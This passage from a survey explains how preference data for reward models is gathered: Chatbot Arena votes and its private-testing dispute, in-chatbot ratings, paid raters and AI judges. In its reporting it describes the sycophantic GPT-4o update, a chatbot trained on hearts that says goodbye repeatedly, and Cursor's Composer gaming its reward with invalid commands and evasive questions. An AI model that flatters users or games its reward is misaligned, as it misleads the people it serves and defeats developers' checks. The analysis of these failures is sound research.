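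A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category, such as coding or mathematics, predicted the outcome (correlation 0.80) better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the main model can exploit any subject on which the reward model is weak. Tests with checkable answers also helped predict the outcome, and mathematics was the most useful. These tests were less predictive than accuracy on votes, but their predictions were just as good after the style adjustment, while those from votes got slightly worse.

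Nine reward models are too few to be conclusive, and OffsetBias did much better than its accuracy on hard prompts would suggest. Arena's voters also both supplied the votes for the test and judged the resulting models, which favours tests made from their votes. The experiment is good evidence about how to please these voters, but it does not show that the resulting models were more accurate or safer. Ivison and colleagues found that training on Arena votes made a model much less safe.

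### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* accuses the site of favouring a few large companies. Many of its authors work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and others are at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. They examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They mainly object that developers could test many unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had 10 in early 2025.

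Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score is partly luck. If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

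LMArena points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who picks the higher score exploits that error.

The operators have a better case on the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. The operators reply that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. The operators calculate that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive after release.

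New votes don't remove a lead that comes from real differences between versions. The operators welcome this because they think a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the "best" version on Arena is the one voters like most, and Llama 4 Maverick showed that they may like a version for its bullet points and emojis. A company with 27 attempts is also more likely to find such a version than a company with one.

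The two sides also disagree about whether the rules were secret. The operators note that LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had publicly announced "preview testing" of new models. But in their reply they also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. They say any developer could test several versions, and that they tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

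### Unequal access to the data

Each battle also shows developers what people ask. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model, while other developers may request at most 20% of the data on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Companies with more private versions on the site receive more prompts, and the site also showed some companies' models more often. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. The operators reply that they show the best models more often because visitors want to use them.

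The operators also accused the paper of undercounting open models, which they said made up 40.9% of the site's activity, not 8.8%. Most of this dispute is about definitions, because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models to Singh and colleagues' estimate raises it to 38.6%.

To measure how useful Arena data is for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. It won 42.7% when Arena data made up 30% of the mixture and 49.9% at 70%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% at 30% and 65.9% at 70%.

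GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the operators are right that the experiment does not measure a gain on the live leaderboard. But it shows that the data can help a model with the kind of prompts the site's visitors write. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared unchanged in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models in battles, although it listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ranking if visitors' prompts change. In a simulation with four models, the researchers gradually shifted the prompts from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order, because its old results no longer reflected how it would do on the new prompts.

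Under the policy that Arena (2026) published in April, the site now keeps a public list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Developers may still test as many versions as the site has room for and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to set a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

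### Votes, data and customers in 2026

People had cast 82 million votes on the site by June 2026, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and about 10 million people were visiting each month. The vote total covers images, video and web design as well as text. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) gives a much lower figure, more than 10 million votes by the same month, perhaps because it counts only some kinds of comparison.

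Little of this data is public. In July 2023, LMSYS released 33,000 conversations with votes and noted that Meta had spent an estimated $8 million on preference data for Llama 2 without publishing it (LMSYS, 2023). LMArena (2025) released another 140,000 conversations, collected between April and July 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 comparisons from this release, nearly as many as HH-RLHF contains, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. But in a January 2026 summary of its recent growth, LMArena counted 50 million votes and only 145,000 released battles, or about three released battles for every thousand votes.

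LMArena (2025) promised in May 2025 that from July it would publish every vote behind the leaderboard and the models' names. Arena's 2026 policy does not repeat the promise and describes what the company releases as "a fraction of the data". Arena has also published the full history of its leaderboards. Outsiders can check a ranking with only the votes and model names, but they need the prompts and answers to train a reward model. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argues that releasing everything would make the leaderboard fairer, since all developers could then learn from the same data.

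AI developers and other businesses fund the site by paying for evaluations. Arena began selling these in September 2025 and reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, The Next Web reports. The price depends on how much testing a customer does, and the service includes samples of the feedback. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. There is no public evidence that paying improves a model's position, but outsiders could rule this out more easily if they had all the votes.

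Arena does not say which companies train on its data. It shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve those models, and LMArena said in 2025 that it gave 20% of its data back to developers. In another post, LMArena called it "a positive thing" when such data helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Meta's customised Llama 4 is the clearest public case of a large company tuning a model for the site's voters, though LMArena did not say in its statement what data Meta used. Singh and colleagues think other companies probably use the data too, either to train on directly or to guide how they choose and generate other training examples.

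## Ratings collected inside chatbots

A company with its own chatbot can collect feedback from its users without Arena's help. It can offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, show two replies and ask which is better, or record what people do next. A code editor, for instance, can record whether a programmer accepts, changes or ignores a suggested line. Usually only the company sees this feedback.

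### From a tap to a reward

When a user chooses between two replies, the choice gives a preference pair. A thumb rating or a heart applies to a single reply, so developers use these ratings to train a reward model to predict the probability p that a reply gets a positive rating. The loss is −ln p if the reply got a positive rating and −ln(1 − p) otherwise.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained on the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can add to messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team built a training set of 1 million replies, 10% of them with hearts, and counted the rest as negative examples. Many of the rest must have gone to people who liked the reply but never use hearts. The reward model still predicted behaviour well. Across 10 versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation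 of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts.

The team then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Only the weight on hearts differed between the copies. The team then tested them on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
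| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the model trained without them.

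Hearts mostly measured tone. Replies became more cheerful, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The 28% rise was from about 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28, so the company was changing the chatbot for everyone based on the reactions of very few users.

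### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

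OpenAI trains its chat models with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

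A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, while the ratings reward scores the flattering reply 0.6 higher. If the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings reward has a weight of 0.3, the honest reply wins by 0.28 to 0.18. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.30 to 0.20, even though the scores from each reward are the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

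OpenAI's tests before the release did not measure flattery. The new version did well on the standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users got it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so the company relied partly on the same kind of feedback to train the model and to approve it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

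By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to the company. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is sure of what it changed and what users saw, but much less sure of the cause.

| Claim | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
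|---|---|
| The update made the model noticeably more flattering | Stated as fact |
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Stated as fact |
| No test before release tracked flattery | Stated as fact |
| The changes combined to cause the problem | An "early assessment" that they "may have played a part" |
| The changes weakened the main reward | "We believe" |
| Thumbs ratings amplified the flattery | "Likely" |
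| Memory made flattery worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

OpenAI could have established the cause by retraining the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring the flattery. Neither post reports such an experiment. In the first post, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but the longer post, published days later, is more cautious. Meta's experiment is stronger evidence that a reward based on ratings can change a chatbot's personality, because its three models differed only in that reward.

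OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Ratings of Anthropic's Claude show a similar problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They looked for ones that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion or scripting every message to a partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

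The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted on the advice or adopted a judgement in a way that went against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm mainly when the user notices it before rating. The study can't show that the risky behaviour caused the thumbs-up, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

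### What users write next

Most people never press a rating button, but many write another message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

The team used a language model to sort the feedback into levels from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. It dropped the unclear cases, which left 186,000 examples, and trained reward models to predict the level. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on a hard test of picking the correct answer regardless of style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, worse than most of the conventional models. Training sets of the same size gave better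 results when they came from ten times as many users.

A few bad labels had a large effect. Users often object when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, so the team used the language model to find justified refusals with negative labels, and corrected 572 of these labels. The smaller reward model preferred justified refusals 90.4% of the time with the corrections, but only 28.5% without them. When the request was harmless, it preferred a helpful answer 72.0% of the time with the corrections and 97.0% without them, so it had learned from the uncorrected labels to favour answering almost anything.

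Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels and a reward model. They show the model its own conversation together with the user's next message, and check how this changes the probability of each token in the original reply. The training signal for a token is

A = ln(probability with the next message / probability without it)

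In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes-or-no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. If seeing the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1, then A is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79, and training makes the comma less likely. An unrelated next message should barely change the probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

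The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3 8B's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The 4-billion-parameter version gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard math and coding problems.

One message can also contain several kinds of feedback, which a thumbs-down would combine into one bit. Someone might correct a fact, ask for an analogy from cooking and then request a poem about something else. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that only the correction should change how the model answers everyone, because the analogy suits only some contexts and the poem request is unrelated to the earlier reply. Their method splits each message into these parts, trains one small add-on to the model on corrections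 and another on optional refinements, and ignores the rest.

### Accepted, edited and ignored code

Programmers give feedback on suggested code as they work. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts the user's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how accepting or rejecting a suggestion becomes a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

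0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For a given number of requests, users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release a retrained version every five hours. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

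Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The team fixed both faults, but noticed the second only because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code.

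Users' corrections can also show a model what it should have written. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections to train CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. When CodeBuddy made a suggestion, the researchers recorded the code on either side of the cursor. After the programmer moved on, the researchers took the code that now filled the gap, had a language model trim it to the length of one suggestion, and trained CodeBuddy to produce it. With 50,000 such examples, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among outside users, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

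A programmer's decision to keep code is imperfect evidence that the code is good. Dong and colleagues warn that the code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick fix before a deadline. Accepting a suggestion is even weaker evidence, since a programmer may accept a flawed one because correcting it is faster than typing the code from scratch.

The design of the editor also affects what people accept or dismiss. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a test in which the editor stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4% with no change to the model. Microsoft uses accepted and dismissed suggestions to test its models on real users, but the reward in training comes from an AI judge.

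### Detecting careless raters

ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. The user knows what they wanted, but may click at random to get back to work. A company can check paid raters by giving them questions whose answers it knows, but it can't check users this way because they choose the questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose detecting careless users by generating the two replies with different models, one better than the other. Careful users should choose the better model's reply more than half the time, and careless users about half the time.

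They give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1. If careful people prefer model A's reply with average probability μ, then

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

A user with η = 1 picks A with probability μ, and a user with η = 0 picks between the two replies at random. The company cannot work out both η and μ from the choices alone. For example, a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and an inattentive one (η = 0.2) with μ = 1 both pick A 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is the same for everyone and that the company already knows it, perhaps because experts have compared a few dozen replies.

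The company must also estimate how attentiveness varies among its users. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a guess, uses it to calculate how attentive each user probably is, updates the guess from those results, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Suppose it estimates that 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest 0.2, and that μ is 0.74. A user who picked A in 35 of 50 comparisons then has a 97% chance of belonging to the attentive group. For a user who picked A 30 times, the chance is 38%.

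Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first on all the data and then on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. With two types of user, as in the example above, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% on one set of prompts and from 67% to 73% on another. When attentiveness varied more smoothly, the gains were 6 percentage points and 1 percentage point.

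The next table shows how the gap between the two models affects the results. The second and third columns give how many times out of 50 each kind of user is expected to pick A, and the others give the trained model's win rate.

| μ | Picks by a user with η = 1 | Picks by a user with η = 0.2 | All users | Filtered users | Filter using true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 49 | 30 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
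| 0.74 | 37 | 27 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 25 | 25 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the models are equally good, the method can't separate careful users from careless ones. A wide gap in quality makes careless users easy to spot, but people then often get a much worse second reply. Cai and Li also note that pairs with very unequal replies can be poor training data for DPO.

Unlike the simulated users, real users may not behave as the formula assumes. Someone who reads carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would get a low attentiveness score, so the filter could remove minority tastes along with random clicks. The filter also would not help with flattery, because if most people prefer the more flattering model, the users who choose it most consistently get the highest attentiveness scores.

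### Private ratings beside forum votes

Companies can gather this feedback on a scale that no forum has matched. Cursor Tab handles almost five times as many requests in a day as Arena collected votes in its first three years, although many of those requests lead to no suggestion. Beginners contribute too, and the feedback is current. A programmer who tries a newly released software library produces evidence about it the same day, whereas Stack Overflow may never get a question about it.

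Outsiders can see almost none of this data. Peng's and Kleine Buening's teams both relied on WildChat, whose replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, models that are now years old. Publishing newer conversations would be harder than publishing forum posts, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and employers' code. OpenAI has described the ratings for the GPT-4o update but has not published them.

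A private rating is also one person's opinion of a reply that usually nobody else will read. This prevents herding, but on a forum, a reader who knows better can vote a wrong answer down or post a correction below it. If a chatbot confirms a user's false belief and the user gives it a thumbs-up, no other reader can object. Averaging millions of such ratings does not remove the bias toward flattery, because most users like being flattered.

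## Commissioned raters and AI judges

Companies rarely share the ratings they collect from chatbot users, so developers who want preference pairs that outsiders can inspect usually pay people to compare answers, use AI judges (language models that decide which of two answers is better), or combine the two. Human raters are expensive, and AI judges still have to learn what people prefer from some source.

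### Specialists paid to compare answers

One of the largest open sets of paid judgements is Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025. It has 40,476 pairs, which anyone may reuse, even commercially, if they credit Nvidia. According to the paper *HelpSteer3-Preference*, more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited raters for general, science and coding questions, and the company Translated recruited them for 13 languages other than English. Science raters needed a relevant degree, coding raters needed experience as software engineers, and language raters had to be fluent in the language they rated.

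The raters compared answers from 17 language models, mostly to prompts that real chatbot users had written. They rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers. They could search the web but not use AI models.

Three to five people judged each pair, and Nvidia kept the three ratings that were closest together. Suppose five raters give 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3. The closest three are 3, 2 and 2. Their average is 2.33, which rounds to a final label of 2. The label doesn't reflect the two raters who preferred the other answer. Nvidia dropped a pair if the closest three ratings were more than two points apart.

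Nvidia calculated the dataset's agreement score of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, after removing the outlying ratings, so it doesn't show how often the raters agreed in the first place. The preference labels in the earlier HelpSteer2 scored 0.88 on the same measure, even though *Diverging Preferences* found that its raters often disagreed.

Nvidia then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the pairs, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It tested them on RM-Bench, which checks whether a model can spot small errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench, which uses hard questions with objectively correct answers. One model had the best RM-Bench score, 82.4%, and another had the best JudgeBench score, 73.7%. Both scores were about 10 points above those of earlier reward models.

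| Training pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Languages other than English | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| English: general, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All | 78.5% | 68.9% |

Training on all the data gave the worst result on both tests. Length bias may be part of the reason. When the correct and incorrect answers were both short, the English and multilingual models each picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's to 78.3%. The two groups of raters worked for different companies and judged different prompts, so the difference between the models could come from the raters, the prompts or the languages.

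The instructions to raters also matter. Nvidia told coding raters to judge comments and style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons scored just 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts. The model might still help a developer who wants readable code.

### Preferences that raters cannot express

Raters can choose only between the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, the ratings cannot reveal that difference, however many raters there are.

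To find out how common this problem is, the team, mostly from Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose the answer they preferred from four for each prompt. The team had prepared three of the answers to express different values, such as a traditional view, a secular view and a balance of the two. The fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models.

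People's choices varied widely in every country, but nearly all the models' answers in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and security. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. Even when a model wrote four separate answers to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one stressed security 30% of the time. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single request raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

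The 41% may overstate the mismatch, because the team's main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply and so gives less weight to people who were happy with what models already write. GPT-4o also classified the models' answers, and was right on 80–91% of the answers the team had labelled by hand.

An earlier dataset, PRISM, tackled the problem by recruiting a demographically balanced group of raters and showing them answers from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues consider it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own. But when they tried four common training and prompting methods on its prompts and answers, none could reliably teach a model these differences in values. All four did much better when the answers came from a single model asked for variety. Diverse raters are of limited use if the answers are all alike, which was probably less of a problem in forum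 threads because different people wrote the answers.

The team used the request for variety to build a new dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so a developer can tell whether raters were closely divided or almost unanimous. Raters explained 44% of their choices. Community Alignment was designed to record disagreement among raters, much of which HelpSteer3's final labels remove.

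### What a paid pair costs

Published labelling costs are rare. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that each pair took raters between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label and cost between $0.10 and $0.70. If the slowest pairs were also the most expensive, they cost only $8.40 an hour. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so these figures probably understate what the work would cost elsewhere.

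A pair like those in HelpSteer3 should cost much more. The conversation and two answers together average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a rater would need four minutes to read them and perhaps another minute to decide and write a short explanation. The table uses an estimate of five minutes per judgement and two possible pay rates, $30 an hour for general raters and $90 for specialists.

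| | At $30 an hour | At $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| One pair, three raters | $7.50 | $22.50 |
| One pair, five raters | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| 40,476 pairs, three raters each | $304,000 | $911,000 |

These estimates leave out recruitment, training, checking and discarded pairs. They also depend heavily on reading time, and a rater who skims could halve the cost. Reddit users supplied the judgements in Stanford's SHP for free. At $7.50 each, its 385,563 pairs would cost about $2.9 million.

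AI labels are far cheaper than human labels. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from AI judges that have seen human examples, and $0.01 per pair for automatic filtering. Even at that price, filtering 25 million pairs would cost $250,000.

### How a small human set can steer AI labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The company collected 40 million existing preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs include prompts or answers written by language models, and many of the labels were unreliable. The company used a small number of human judgements to decide which labels to trust.

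The first stage began with about 80,000 pairs. Language models described each one, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer would need. People then checked the labels. They could use search engines and AI models but had to make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 raters worked for about nine months and together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, or roughly 100,000 in total.

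AI judges labelled many more. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and used its mistakes to decide what to label next:

- If the reward model picked the wrong answer in a human-checked pair, the system fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
- If it picked the right answer with probability p, the system fetched 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up. A confident prediction of 0.9 led to one new pair, and an uncertain 0.6 led to four.
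- Several AI judges labelled the new pairs. Each judge first saw up to eight similar pairs with human labels, and the system combined the judges' votes.

The team repeated this for eight rounds, producing about a million pairs. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs, and nobody checked their labels individually. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. A pair kept its original label only if the label matched this model's output and that of either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

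This left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. The new model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, well above the HelpSteer3 models. Adding many of the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6. Many of the original labels were therefore probably wrong.

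The team also trained reward models on existing datasets without cleaning them. The average score was 68.2 with HelpSteer3, 64.7 with eli5_rlhf, which is based on Reddit votes for simple explanations, and 61.7 with 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Training on all the datasets combined gave 68.9, slightly below the score from the best single dataset.

### What happened without human checks

Liu and colleagues tested whether the human labels mattered by repeating the first stage without them. The AI judges saw no human examples, and the reward model filtered the pairs as before. After eight rounds, the resulting reward model scored about 74, compared with 83 for the full method and 72 for training on the original labels. The team did not repeat the second stage, so the effect on the finished model is unknown.

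Smaller tests of a single round gave similar results. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. People did well partly because they had help: raters who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Raters who also had the AI-written descriptions improved it by 1.1, and those who had search engines and AI models as well improved it by 3.2. The experiment therefore supports having people work with AI tools more than unaided human judgement.

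The team also had different labellers redo the human-checked pairs. The table shows how often they matched the original labels.

| Labeller | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges guided by people and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels came from people who could use AI tools, which gives an advantage to methods that combine people and AI. The raters followed written guidelines for each pair and skipped pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. Clear, consistent labels are easier for a reward model to learn, but they may represent fewer people.

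### Replacing human labels with confident guesses

Skywork's judges included some of the strongest models of 2025. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested judges with no more than 500 million parameters. They trained a small model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset, had it label the other 70%, and used DPO to train a much larger model on the new labels.

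Each pair counted in proportion to the small model's confidence. If the small model gave its preferred answer a Bradley-Terry probability of p, the pair's weight was

C = 2 × (p − 0.5)

A coin toss (p = 0.5) has a weight of 0, a weak preference (p = 0.55) has 0.1, and near-certainty (p = 0.99) has 0.98.

The researchers measured how often a separate reward model scored a model's answers higher after DPO than before it. Averaged over four Qwen models trained on HH-RLHF, the rate was 73.1% with the weighted AI labels and 67.3% with human labels for the same pairs. On four SHP subreddits, covering academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, the averages were 56.6% with the weighted AI labels and 53.9% with Reddit's votes.

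This is surprising, because the small models matched only about 64% of the human labels in HH-RLHF. They may have learned the most common patterns in the human labels and ignored some of the noise, or the weights may have reduced the influence of close comparisons. In one set of tests, a large model trained on all the small model's labels, without weights, did about as well as one trained on human labels (60.8% and 60.4%). Using only the most confident 30% of labels raised the rate to 66.9%. The researchers did not weight the human labels in the same way, so the gain may come from choosing clearer pairs rather than from better labels. Stanford's team had also improved a reward model partly by dropping pairs with close vote counts.

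AI models, not people, judged the results. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the HH-RLHF answers, and one of Stanford's SteamSHP models, itself trained on SHP votes, scored the SHP answers. GPT-4 also preferred the new method on average. The study used UltraFeedback as a third source of human labels, although GPT-4 had made those labels.

The small model could be highly confident in a label that made little sense. In one HH-RLHF prompt, someone wanted to get away with not paying taxes. The model gave a weight of 0.9999 to preferring the reply "You can download it from your browser" over another that was just as puzzling.

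The method also failed when the larger model kept generating new answers during training. The small model then had to judge text unlike its training examples. On HH-RLHF, the success rate was 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when a dedicated reward model supplied the labels. Afzali and colleagues suggest that the small model would need regular updates. Their results support using fewer human labels on a fixed dataset, but not using old ones indefinitely.

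### Learning from people's reasons

A preference label doesn't show why one answer is better. Some newer reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one. Developers often train them by rewarding correct choices, but there are only two options, so a model can choose correctly even after writing a wrong critique.

In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues used human critiques to address this. Their October 2026 study combined 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs that had written human critiques with 48,000 pairs that had only labels. A language model turned each human critique into a list of key points that a good critique should make. A second model learned from these to write such lists for any pair, including the 48,000 without human critiques. A third model compared the reward model's critique with the list and scored it as

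q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique got right, u is the number it missed, and e is the number it got wrong. If a critique gets three points right, misses one and gets one wrong, its score is 6/9, or 0.67. If it gets three right and misses two, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The reward model got nothing for choosing the wrong answer, and 1 plus a bonus proportional to q for choosing the right one.

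Google's Gemma 3 12B, trained this way as a reward model, averaged 70.3 on seven tests, compared with 67.4 when only correct choices earned a reward. Its critiques were unreliable for 17.1% of its correct choices, compared with 25.8% when the team removed the bonus for good critiques. Results improved steadily as the number of human critiques rose from 0 to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000.

This gets more use out of a small amount of human writing, but AI models process that writing at almost every step. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max turned the human critiques into key points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether the final critiques were reliable. Either model could misread what the human critic meant.

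### Do AI judges make human labels unnecessary?

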